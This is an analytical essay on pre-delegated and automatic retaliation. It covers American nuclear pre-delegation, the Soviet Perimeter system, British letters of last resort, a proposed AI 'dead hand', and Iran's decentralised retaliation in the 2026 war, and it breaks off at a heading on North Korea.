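In the mid-1950s Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the detailed instructions that followed. The commanders with authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders could launch nuclear weapons between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's.

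The drafters listed the attacks that would permit a nuclear reply, to stop a commander from answering a border clash with nuclear weapons. The list included a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine launching missiles at it, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The assault abroad did not have to be nuclear. In Burr's example, if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself.

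Commanders had the most freedom in defence. Bundy's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, written for Lyndon Johnson in 1964, covered four emergencies. Two of them involved defending the United States, against an air or space attack and against submarines about to fire missiles at it. In these cases commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president, but only against military targets in the air or at sea. Eisenhower had thought such use, far from civilian populations, "a very much less serious matter". It was still a large exception, because American plans called for thousands of air defence weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

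In the other two emergencies, an attack on the United States or on its forces abroad, a commander had to make every effort he could, without losing his command, to reach the president or a successor. If the head of Strategic Air Command could reach neither after a Soviet strategic attack on the United States, he had instructions to attack the Soviet Union. A commander abroad who could reach neither could use nuclear weapons against the forces attacking him, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government records, attributes this limit to the presidents' fear that a clash over somewhere like Berlin would automatically become a general war.

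The documents contain several other safeguards:

- A February 1957 draft, described on the website The President and the Bomb under the title *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the weapons and military targets that were necessary. They also had to report any use to the president immediately.
- The orders to Strategic Air Command, which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, dealt with the case in which a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
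- The equivalent orders for the Atlantic, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told the commander to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. He also had to respect agreements with the countries they flew from.
- The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or a successor.
- Commanders could not pass the authority down, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe, without the president's specific approval.

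Eisenhower edited the wording himself because he did not want anyone to assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He also wanted the Pentagon to brief the commanders in person so that they all understood the instructions the same way.

That was a reasonable worry. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Burr's list includes only attacks already under way, not massing aircraft. LeMay spoke before the detailed instructions existed, but his remark shows how differently a commander and a president might judge when an attack had begun.

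The safeguards also did little to limit the scale of the response. The first integrated American war plan, which took effect in the early 1960s, listed 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in China and other communist countries, according to the histories summarised by Burr and Savranskaya (2009) in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The plan's sixteen options differed mainly in how many forces would be ready.

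Burr (2012) revealed that until October 1968, American instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, so a Soviet officer's mistake could have led the United States to destroy China. President Johnson changed the policy after his advisers recommended letting commanders respond against one country alone and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The old rule had lasted through several administrations, even though one president had edited the instructions line by line.

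### Secrecy, locks and later presidents

The clearest reason for secrecy in Eisenhower's records is concern about allies. At a meeting in June 1958, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that allied governments were bound to learn of the instructions and might then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their territory, or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

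Johnson later had a domestic political reason to keep the authorisations secret. During the 1964 election campaign his opponent, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, and Johnson denied that they had any. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The secrecy also made it harder for insiders to examine the system. Even people who wrote top secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear communications felt unable to discuss the authorisations, according to the National Security Archive. Scholars first described them publicly in the early 1980s.

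In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with a code, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks could stop a thief or a rogue crew, but pre-delegation could work only if the commanders had the codes too. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that both the American and the Russian military still held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. The locks therefore could not stop the high command from ordering one.

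It is unclear how much of the American system remains. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the government planned to revoke at least part of it in 1976. Blair thought that versions had lasted until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in force in 1993. The 1998 Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. The White House declined to comment.

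### How Perimeter was meant to work

In the 1960s the Soviet missile force could hardly retaliate at all, whoever gave the order. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the Soviet General Staff, recalled that crews needed five or six hours to fuel missiles and attach warheads. Soviet strategy therefore favoured striking first if war seemed certain. By about 1970 the Soviet Union could launch missiles within a minute or two, but its communications remained fragile. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a senior official in the missile forces, calculated that only 2 per cent of the missiles could be launched after a full-scale American attack, while another institute estimated 10 per cent.

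Danilevich gave his account to Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, whose *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* collects interviews that the Pentagon commissioned as the Cold War ended. He said that the General Staff first worked on preventing unauthorised launches and then turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee an authorised one. Perimeter was part of the answer. The steps below combine Blair's account with Thompson's (2009) Wired article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Blair drew on Russians who had designed and run the system, and Thompson relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped to build it.

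1. *Activation.* A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. In Blair's version, the General Staff sends a radio bunker south of Moscow part of the code that normally prevents lower ranks from launching missiles.
2. *Detection.* Sensors look for the shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. *A check for surviving leaders.* If the sensors seem to have detected an explosion, the system tests its links to the General Staff. A working link means that somebody may still be able to give orders, and the system holds back.
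4. *Transfer of authority.* If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. *Transmission.* The bunker sends the order to command rockets, which carry radio transmitters, at sites up to 600 miles away. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the launch order. The nuclear missiles can then fire without any action by their own crews.

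The activation step greatly reduces the chance of an accident. If the error-prone program from the earlier example were on for three weeks instead of ten years, it would make about 30,000 checks, with about a 3 per cent chance of a false activation. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, made the same point when Hines and colleagues asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, replying that it was not switched on.

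But the error rate may rise in a crisis. Conventional bombing could cut the communication lines to the General Staff and shake the ground near a sensor, so one event would produce several of the signs the system is designed to detect. Blair thought it impossible to know the risk of an accidental launch, but he was sure it grew in a nuclear crisis.

American intelligence saw part of the system at work on 13 November 1984 but apparently did not recognise it at first. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a large SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The missile took off forty minutes after the rocket had launched and flew to a test area in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast.

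### Disputes about the automatic version

The accounts mostly agree about the command rockets but disagree about whether the rockets could launch without a person's decision. The interviews by Hines and colleagues contain conflicting accounts on this point.

Korobushin said in December 1992 that Russia had an automatic system in place. He said light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre were gone. Vitalii Kataev, a former defence official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, also described an automatic trigger that leaders could unblock in a crisis.

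Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, gave a different account in September 1993. He told Hines and colleagues that his institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984, rejected it, he said, and it was never built. Surikov added that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who later said the system existed.

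Danilevich seems to have first described a missile that would signal the remaining weapons to launch once seismic sensors detected a massive strike. Later in the same interview, he said the leadership had rejected the idea of an automatic trigger because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. He may have been describing the command rockets in one answer and their automatic trigger in the other, but the interview record marks some of his words as unclear and does not settle this. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that some of their summaries rest on notes or memory.

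The 1984 test does not resolve the dispute either. It showed that a rocket could pass an order to a distant missile, but in Blair's account the exercise began with a message from the General Staff. He does not describe sensors detecting a simulated explosion or triggering the launch. A rocket launched on a human order would have looked the same to American intelligence as one launched automatically.

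Even the accounts that put people in the bunker differ about their role. Blair describes a small team that carries out mechanical procedures while everything else is automatic. In Thompson's version, an officer makes the final decision amid signs that his country has been destroyed, with a checklist he has trained to follow. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, and Yarynich could not say whether he would launch. If Thompson is right, an attacker who knew all about Perimeter would still have had to guess whether the officer would launch.

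The system seems to have survived the Soviet Union. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place in 2009 but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. These accounts don't establish how much of the system is automatic today.

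### The British letters of last resort

Britain relies on letters that each new prime minister writes by hand, giving the same instructions to the captains of the navy's four missile submarines. The navy has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The prime minister also names deputies who can decide if he or she is dead or out of contact, so the letters matter only if the deputies cannot be reached either.

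The historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed many of the people involved, reports that a captain must make a series of checks before opening the prime minister's letter. One is said to be whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. In the letter, the prime minister can reportedly order retaliation, forbid it, leave the decision to the captain, or put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States. British submarines can launch their missiles without a code from shore, but several crew members have to cooperate.

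The prime minister writes the letter soon after taking office, with almost none of the evidence that might inform the decision, including who will attack, how badly, or whether by mistake. The submarine captain who opens it may know little more. Silence from London would suggest a catastrophe but would not identify the attacker, so if the letter orders retaliation, the captain may have to work out whom to retaliate against.

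Prime ministers do not reveal what they wrote, but some politicians have later described how they felt about retaliation. James Callaghan said he would have given the order if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, whom Harold Wilson had named as a deputy for this purpose, said after the Cold War that he would not have retaliated, which the Soviet Union could not have known at the time.

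### What an enemy could know

| | Trigger | Who may act | Who can stop it | What an enemy could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pre-delegation, about 1959–68 | A listed attack, with the president out of reach or, for defensive uses, no time to ask | Up to seven senior commanders | The president, once back in contact, or a commander who decides not to act | Rumours, some public hints and a presidential denial |
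| Perimeter | Activation in a crisis, signs of nuclear explosions, and silence from the General Staff | Officers in a bunker or, in some accounts, the machine alone | The General Staff while its links work, and perhaps the officers | Very little before the 1990s |
| British letters | Prolonged silence from London and other evidence that the government is gone | A submarine captain with the crew's cooperation | Any lawful authority that makes contact, or a crew that refuses | That the letters exist, but not their contents |

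A secret standing rule for retaliation can deter an attacker that suspects it exists. Suppose the attacker thinks retaliation has a 10 per cent chance of happening without the rule and a 90 per cent chance with it. If the attacker thinks the rule exists with probability s, it puts the overall chance of retaliation at 0.1 + 0.8s. An attacker that would hold back at a 40 per cent chance of retaliation would therefore need to think the rule at least 37.5 per cent likely to exist. If the attacker has never considered that the rule might exist, the rule adds nothing to deterrence, however reliably it would work.

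Moscow had some reason to suspect American pre-delegation. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at Strategic Air Command, had told Congress that he held "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, and Goldwater raised the matter publicly. Johnson's denial may have reassured voters, but if Soviet leaders believed it, it also made a strike on Washington look more promising. The orders still kept the American arsenal usable after such a strike.

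Perimeter is the hardest case to explain as a deterrent because the Soviet Union kept it secret, though it could have announced that the system existed without publishing its sensors or codes. The secret held so well that when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, according to ABC News, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Thompson attributes the silence partly to general secrecy and partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system.

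Danilevich recalled that the Soviet government repeatedly promised in public to answer a single American nuclear weapon with its full nuclear force. He called this propaganda and said that in practice the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. The Soviet Union therefore did not intend to carry out its public threat, but it kept secret a system that might actually have retaliated without its leaders.

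Russian officials have since been more open. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, mentioned the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Medvedev didn't reveal how the system works, but his remark reminded Americans that killing Russia's leaders might not prevent retaliation. North Korea has gone further and put its rule for automatic retaliation into a published law.

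In Britain everybody knows that the submarines and letters exist, so an attacker has to guess only what the letters say. If a one-in-ten chance of losing its cities is enough to deter it, it will be deterred even if it doubts that most prime ministers would order retaliation. A prime minister can therefore forbid retaliation in the letter and still deter an attack, provided nobody finds out. This gives prime ministers a reason to sound willing in public whatever they have written. When a member of Parliament asked Theresa May in 2016 whether she would authorise a nuclear strike that could kill a hundred thousand innocent people, she said yes. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, had said the year before that he would never use nuclear weapons. If he had become prime minister, an attacker would have had good reason to think that his letter did not order retaliation.

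### Perimeter as a brake on Soviet leaders

Thompson found an explanation for Perimeter that holds even if the Americans did not know about it. Two of his sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, told him that its purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. By their account, the Soviets built it so that a leader could switch it on and wait, gaining the extra time to think that Depp and Scharre allowed for in theory.

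The Soviet Union was under real pressure to launch early. American commanders could compare warnings from satellites with independent warnings from distant radars. The Soviet Union could not rely on two types of sensor in the same way, and its early radars gave only five or ten minutes' notice. Danilevich remembered worries that flocks of geese would cause false alarms, and in September 1983 the new Soviet warning satellites falsely reported an American attack.

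A rough calculation shows how Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be four times as bad as failing to retaliate for a real attack. If waiting means losing the chance to retaliate, he will launch when he thinks the warning is more than 80 per cent likely to be true. If Perimeter gives him a 75 per cent chance of retaliating anyway, the expected loss from waiting during a real attack falls to a quarter of what it was. He will then launch only when he thinks the warning is more than 94 per cent likely to be true, so some pressure to launch remains.

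This explanation fits the secrecy well, since only Soviet leaders had to know about the system for it to calm them, but it fits the rest of Soviet planning less well. Korobushin said he designed the missile forces' control systems mainly to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. By his account, satellites could detect American missiles about thirty minutes before they arrived, and radar could confirm their course about fourteen minutes before the first explosion. The leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide, because their order would reach every launch site in thirteen seconds. A government that trusted Perimeter would have had less reason to spend billions of roubles on such speed.

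Both systems may have been useful, with Perimeter as insurance for leaders who hesitated. But the people who describe it as a safety measure spoke to a Western journalist long after the event, and one of them helped to build it. Minutes of the decision to deploy Perimeter, or instructions for leaders to wait once it was on, would be stronger evidence, but neither is public.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

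Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed in 2019 that the United States build a system of its own. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article for War on the Rocks, they argued that faster and stealthier missiles would soon leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order. They considered other remedies, including better warning and forces that could absorb a first strike. Their proposed system would use AI to detect an attack and direct American forces according to decisions made in advance. As they expected, the proposal reminded readers of *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film about a doomsday machine.

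Lowther and McGiffin's system would solve a different problem from Perimeter's. By every account, Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions that have already happened, so an attack that exists only on a radar screen cannot trigger it. Lowther and McGiffin worried about the minutes before the missiles land, and a machine that saves those minutes has to act on warning, when the evidence is weakest. If it waited for explosions, it would be closer to Perimeter, but its speed in detecting the attack would hardly matter. To protect against a surprise attack, it would also have to stay on in peacetime, without Perimeter's activation step. It would then run for years, with many opportunities for error.

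Lowther and McGiffin's proposal had little military support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in September 2019 that he supported military AI as strongly as anyone but made an exception for nuclear command and control. He had read their article and said his answer to its title was no. Luke O'Brien argued in *Whither Skynet?*, also published in War on the Rocks, that the idea should not be revived. In 2024, Lowther and McGiffin published a second article arguing that America needed a dead hand more than ever.

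Missile submarines probably weaken the case for the proposal the most. As long as enough of them would survive an attack, a president or successor can take hours to find out what happened. A successor might still be hard to find, but pre-delegation or a British-style letter would deal with that without a machine that has to recognise an attack in minutes. A dead hand becomes more attractive only if an enemy can find the submarines or cut them off from all orders.

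Blair had wanted to give leaders more time to decide by making nuclear weapons slower to launch. In 1993 he urged the United States to revoke any pre-delegated authority to launch a nuclear strike and to prepare to take its nuclear forces off alert and store warheads apart from their missiles. Nobody could then launch most of the arsenal within minutes, even with an automated system. Danilevich, who had worked at the centre of Soviet nuclear planning, preferred protected weapons. He thought that mobile missiles and submarines, with several command centres able to reach them, had made a dead hand unnecessary, because a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage.

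## Iran in 2026: retaliation after the leadership was killed

Iran had to use its plan for retaliating without a leader, whereas no government ever had to carry out the similar orders written during the Cold War. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of the country's top commanders. Iran fired its first missiles at Israel within hours. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which was separate from the regular army and answered directly to Khamenei, had spent about twenty years preparing to fight without orders from Tehran. The weapons were conventional and people held the authority to fire them, so the war is a test of authority granted in advance, not of AI.

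### The mosaic defence

General Mohammad Ali Jafari introduced the plan, known as mosaic defence, in 2005, two years before he took command of the Guards. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026) traces it to Iranian study of American wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, where strikes on highly centralised governments often turned the fighting in America's favour within weeks. The Guards reorganised into 31 commands, one for each province. Each has its own headquarters, intelligence and stock of weapons, and can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, said commanders cut off from Tehran have the power to make decisions and keep their forces fighting.

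Jafari's plan was mainly for resisting an invasion. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) describes how the regular army would meet the invader first, while the Guards and the Basij attacked its supply lines and drew it into the cities. A provincial commander fighting an invader can see the enemy and knows the ground. But to decide whether to fire at a port in another country, the commander has to know which governments Iran wants to punish and which it still needs. The Guards' ballistic missiles also belong to a separate branch, the Aerospace Force, so it is unclear how far a provincial commander could order their launch.

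A Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), which drew on six Iranian and regional sources, reported that the Guards had also delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack because they expected to lose their leaders. The deputy defence minister, Reza Talaeinik, said on television that everyone in the command structure had named successors across three ranks.

A named successor restores the chain of command so that somebody can give new orders, while authority delegated in advance lets a unit act before the chain is restored. An attacker who kills the leader and sees missiles coming two hours later cannot easily tell whether a successor ordered the launch or a unit acted on authority it already had.

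### The first two days

The strike on Khamenei's compound in Tehran came during a meeting with senior officials. Guards commander Mohammad Pakpour, defence minister Aziz Nasirzadeh and chief of the general staff Abdol Rahim Mousavi died the same day, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group that followed the war daily.

Iran fired its first barrage within two hours of the start of the attack, according to The Aviationist (2026), a military aviation site. In June 2025, Israel had opened a twelve-day war by killing senior commanders, and the disruption made Iran slower to respond. Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said retaliation began in less than twelve hours in 2025 and "even faster" in 2026.

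Iran retaliated across much of the region. Long War Journal's *Iran expands retaliation for US-Israel campaign across Arab states (February 28–March 2)* cites Bloomberg figures totalling about 385 missiles and 880 drones fired at five Arab states by the end of 1 March. These counts are rough, since they include only nine drones for Bahrain, while the Institute for the Study of War reports that Bahrain intercepted 145. By 2 March, the United States had announced the deaths of six of its troops, and Qatar had halted production of liquefied natural gas because of Iranian drones.

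Bloomberg Government's *US, Israel Launch Attacks on Iran as Trump Urges Uprising* described Iran's response as larger and faster than the one in June 2025. The Institute for the Study of War found that Iran's fire at Israel was much weaker than in June. Both can be right, because Iran was now spreading its fire across many more countries.

On 1 March Araghchi told Al Jazeera that Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given to them in advance. Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) has the fullest version of his words. Araghchi, a senior member of the government but not part of the chain of command, was describing pre-delegation.

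Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) disputes that local officers chose the targets. It notes that Iran hit the Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which suggests a regional operation planned beforehand. The Guards also announced the attacks under a single name, True Promise 4. A prepared plan is compatible with Araghchi's account if the units already had permission to start it, but the planners in Tehran would then be responsible for the targets.

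A surviving leader may also have given the order. Khamenei had reportedly chosen Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former Guards commander, to direct the armed forces if the United States attacked. Nobody has published the orders from those hours. The speed of the reply is therefore good evidence that killing Khamenei did not take away Iran's authority to fire, but weaker evidence that isolated commanders used it.

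### Small salvoes

Iran sent about twenty separate barrages at Israel on the first day, but by one account each contained only two to four missiles. Small barrages are easier to stop because air defences can engage only so many missiles at once. If a defender can stop ten at a time, thirty of forty missiles get through when they all arrive together, but none get through when they arrive in ten separate groups of four. Units that fire on their own authority but cannot synchronise their launches may therefore make retaliation very likely without making it very harmful.

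Colin Clarke, the Soufan Center's director, expected this weakness. He told RFE/RL that decentralised units would be harder to find and destroy, but less effective because "they won't achieve critical mass". This is less of a problem for drones. The Soufan Center puts the cost of an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, so shooting down even a lone drone can be expensive for the defender.

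The weak salvoes may also have had causes other than delegation. American and Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers and had killed many of the officers who would have coordinated a large attack. Unnamed sources told opposition media that some commanders and soldiers had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of bombing. The Institute for the Study of War thought that launcher losses and damage to the command system had both limited Iran's fire.

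The day-to-day change helps separate these causes. The figures for Israel come from the institute. Those for the Emirates on 1 March come from subtracting Long War Journal's first-day count from the two-day total, though the reporting periods don't match exactly.

| | 28 February | 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Missile barrages at Israel | 20 | 4 |
| Missiles at the Emirates | 137 | 28 |
| Drones at the Emirates | 209 | 332 |

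Missile fire fell by about four-fifths against both countries, while drone fire at the Emirates rose by more than half. The loss of launchers fits these figures better than the explanation that units mainly lacked orders or were too confused to act, which should have reduced drone fire as well. A ballistic missile needs a large launcher that aircraft can find, and Israel had struck dozens of launchers at one base near Tabriz on the first day. Iran may also have been saving its missiles for a long war.

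It is harder to explain why the barrages were so small from the start. Isolated units firing on general instructions would produce that pattern, but a well-connected force would too if its crews dared to bring out only a few launchers at a time while enemy aircraft were overhead. Long War Journal even described the first day's fire at American bases as coordinated.

Carvalho and Rego credit the mosaic defence with Iran's greater endurance in 2026 than in June 2025. They think that the deaths of generals, as well as the destruction of launchers, made Iran's salvoes less coordinated as the earlier war went on. But they also note that the June attack caught Iran by surprise, whereas an American military build-up gave it time to prepare in 2026. Iran had also rebuilt much of its missile stock between the wars. Any of these differences could have helped it keep firing, so the comparison doesn't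 settle how much the mosaic defence contributed.

### Oman and Turkey

On 1 March two drones struck the port of Duqm in Oman, the country that had been carrying messages between Iran and the United States. Araghchi said in the same interview that the strike was "not our choice" and that the armed forces had already been warned to be careful about their targets. He did not say which unit launched the drones or why it chose Duqm. The Soufan Center took him to mean that units Tehran could not reach had made a mistake.

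A plausible explanation involves no malfunction or disobedience. The American navy has had regular access to Duqm since 2019, and the port can handle the ships that carry heavy military equipment. An officer with general instructions to attack American facilities in the region could reasonably have put the port on his target list, though a foreign minister would have left it off because Iran needed Oman as a mediator. If so, the fault was in the rule's list of permitted actions, and one line exempting Oman would have prevented the strike. American instructions in the 1960s set a similar limit, barring commanders abroad from hitting Soviet territory unless the United States was itself under attack.

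Araghchi also had a motive to describe a deliberate strike as an accident, since that would let Iran frighten Oman and keep using it as a go-between. On the day he disowned the attack, he used the mosaic defence as an excuse to Oman while also presenting it to Washington as a strength. He wrote on X that bombing Tehran had no effect on Iran's ability to fight, and that the mosaic defence would let Iran decide when and how the war ended.

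Turkey, a member of NATO, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March. Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport in its Nakhchivan region the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims. Experts told RFE/RL that decentralised command made uncoordinated strikes and navigation errors more likely, but nobody has shown publicly that a delegated unit fired at either country. Some missiles may well have gone astray, since Britain's defence secretary reported two heading towards Cyprus on 1 March but did not think Iran had been aiming at the island.

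Delegation made the denials harder to believe. A commander who controls every launch can say with some authority that his forces did not fire, but one whose units are isolated and choosing their own targets may not know. Turkey and its allies would then have to decide whether they had been attacked, knowing that the denial could be a lie or a mistake.

### The order to stop attacking neighbours

On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian, a member of the three-man council that had taken over Khamenei's duties, apologised to Iran's neighbours in a video message. He said the council had told the armed forces that "from now on, they should not attack neighboring countries" unless those countries attacked Iran (Fortune, 2026). By his account, the forces had until then operated under a kind of "fire at will" authority (Tag, 2026), which he blamed on the deaths of their commanders.

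The attacks continued. To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper, reported that the Emirates intercepted 119 drones and 15 ballistic missiles that day. Some may have come before the message, but hours after it the Guards announced they had struck Al Dhafra, an air base near Abu Dhabi that supports American operations. By the next day Pezeshkian had backed away from his promise after hardliners criticised him, according to The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026).

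Broken communications might explain why some units kept firing, but not why the Guards publicly claimed the strike on Al Dhafra. If the Guards had accepted the order and merely failed to reach one of their units, they would have had little reason to publicise the strike. The order also made an exception for countries attacking Iran, and the Guards could argue that it applied because American forces at Al Dhafra were taking part in the war from Emirati territory.

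Later reporting suggests that the problem lay with senior commanders. In April opposition media reported that Pezeshkian had criticised Ahmad Vahidi, the new head of the Guards, and Ali Abdollahi, who had taken over the general staff, for "unilaterally" escalating the strikes on Gulf states (summarised in Institute for the Study of War, 2026). The report comes from the government's opponents and may be wrong. If it is right, the people ignoring the president were running the war, not cut off in the provinces.

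Killing Khamenei made delegated authority harder to withdraw. The Guards had answered to him alone. The council inherited his legal powers, but the Guards could treat an order from Pezeshkian as one politician's opinion. In the Cold War, American pre-delegation lapsed once a commander could reach the president or a successor. That arrangement works only if the commander accepts that person's right to give orders. Killing a leader may therefore remove the only person able to call off the retaliation.

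The same applies to the people who might negotiate an end to the fighting. In mid-March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, who had been in indirect talks with Washington. Iran and the United States agreed a ceasefire in April. The ceasefire would be a better test of whether Tehran could recall its units, but these accounts do not describe what individual units did during it.

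### Why the arrangement did not prevent the attack

The United States and Israel almost certainly knew about the mosaic defence, which the Guards had announced two decades earlier. Three weeks before the war, Araghchi publicly warned that Iran would hit American bases in the region if the United States attacked, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. On 22 February the New York Times described Khamenei's plans for who would run the country if he were killed. The general instructions were probably secret, but the attackers had good reason to expect that someone would fire back.

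American and Israeli planners may still have doubted that the arrangement would work well. The doctrine already existed in June 2025, when killing commanders still slowed and disorganised Iran's reply. The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* reported that the scale of the response in 2026 surprised many, and Carvalho and Rego write that it caught the United States off guard. Neither article shows what the planners had predicted.

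The planners of the attack seem to have expected retaliation and decided to bear it, rather than relying on Khamenei's death to prevent it. From the first hours, the attackers also bombed launchers, missile bases and air defences, while American forces in the region shot down incoming missiles and drones. When Time magazine asked Donald Trump during the war about possible attacks on American soil, he said that "when you go to war, some people will die".

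Retaliation was also easier for them to accept because they wanted to bring down the Islamic Republic and destroy its missile and nuclear programmes. The earlier first-strike calculation left out anything an attacker might gain by fighting. In one of its examples, an attacker facing certain retaliation expects to lose 40 by striking, so it waits. If it also expects to gain 50 from the fall of the enemy government, it attacks, because the certainty of retaliation doesn't reduce that gain.

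Wu's case for fixed rules assumes that attackers kill leaders mainly to weaken retaliation. In this war, killing the leaders was also part of the goal. Usher (2026) reports in *Killing Khamenei* that Israel's defence minister authorised the military to kill any senior Iranian official without further approval from civilian leaders. This authorisation was a form of pre-delegation, but for attack instead of retaliation. Israel used it to kill Larijani and two other senior figures after two weeks in which the loss of leaders had not stopped Iranian fire.

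Iran came fairly close to what Wu calls decapitation irrelevance, at least in that it still retaliated after its leader was killed, but the prospect of retaliation did not prevent the killing. The case does not clearly refute Wu, because his argument requires the attacker to expect retaliation with high confidence and to fear its effects, and the planners' private estimates are unknown. His argument is also strongest for pre-emption, and a campaign to overthrow a government is harder to deter by ensuring that the government can retaliate after its leader's death.

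### Rebuilding central command

The surviving leaders drew a different lesson from the war than Araghchi's post on X suggests. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March. On 10 August he told Abdollahi to complete the merger of the general staff, which sets military policy, with the Khatam ol Anbia headquarters, which directs joint operations in wartime. Ali Khamenei had separated the two in 2016.

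The Institute for the Study of War thinks the merger is meant to speed up wartime decisions and improve coordination between the Guards and the regular army. It links the change to the strikes of 2025 and 2026, which probably made it harder for Iranian forces to respond together. Iran had created a Defence Council for a similar purpose in August 2025, so its leaders were already trying to strengthen central control before they had to fight without Khamenei.

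Mojtaba also confirmed Vahidi and Abdollahi in their posts, which mostly formalised arrangements several months old. The institute could not independently verify that he made the appointments himself. *Iran’s new military command and strategic shift toward offensive deterrence* (2026), from the state television channel Press TV, presents the appointments as a move towards unified command and lists popular mobilisation among the new priorities.

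This does not mean that the provincial commands have lost their authority to act alone. A single headquarters can coordinate large salvoes while it survives, and the commands can follow general instructions if it is destroyed. Jafari, who designed the mosaic defence, is now one of the most influential figures around the new supreme leader, according to *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026), and seems unlikely to dismantle it. But the more the merger makes Iran depend on one headquarters to coordinate its fire, the more an enemy can gain by destroying that headquarters.

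## North Korea's law on automatic nuclear retaliation

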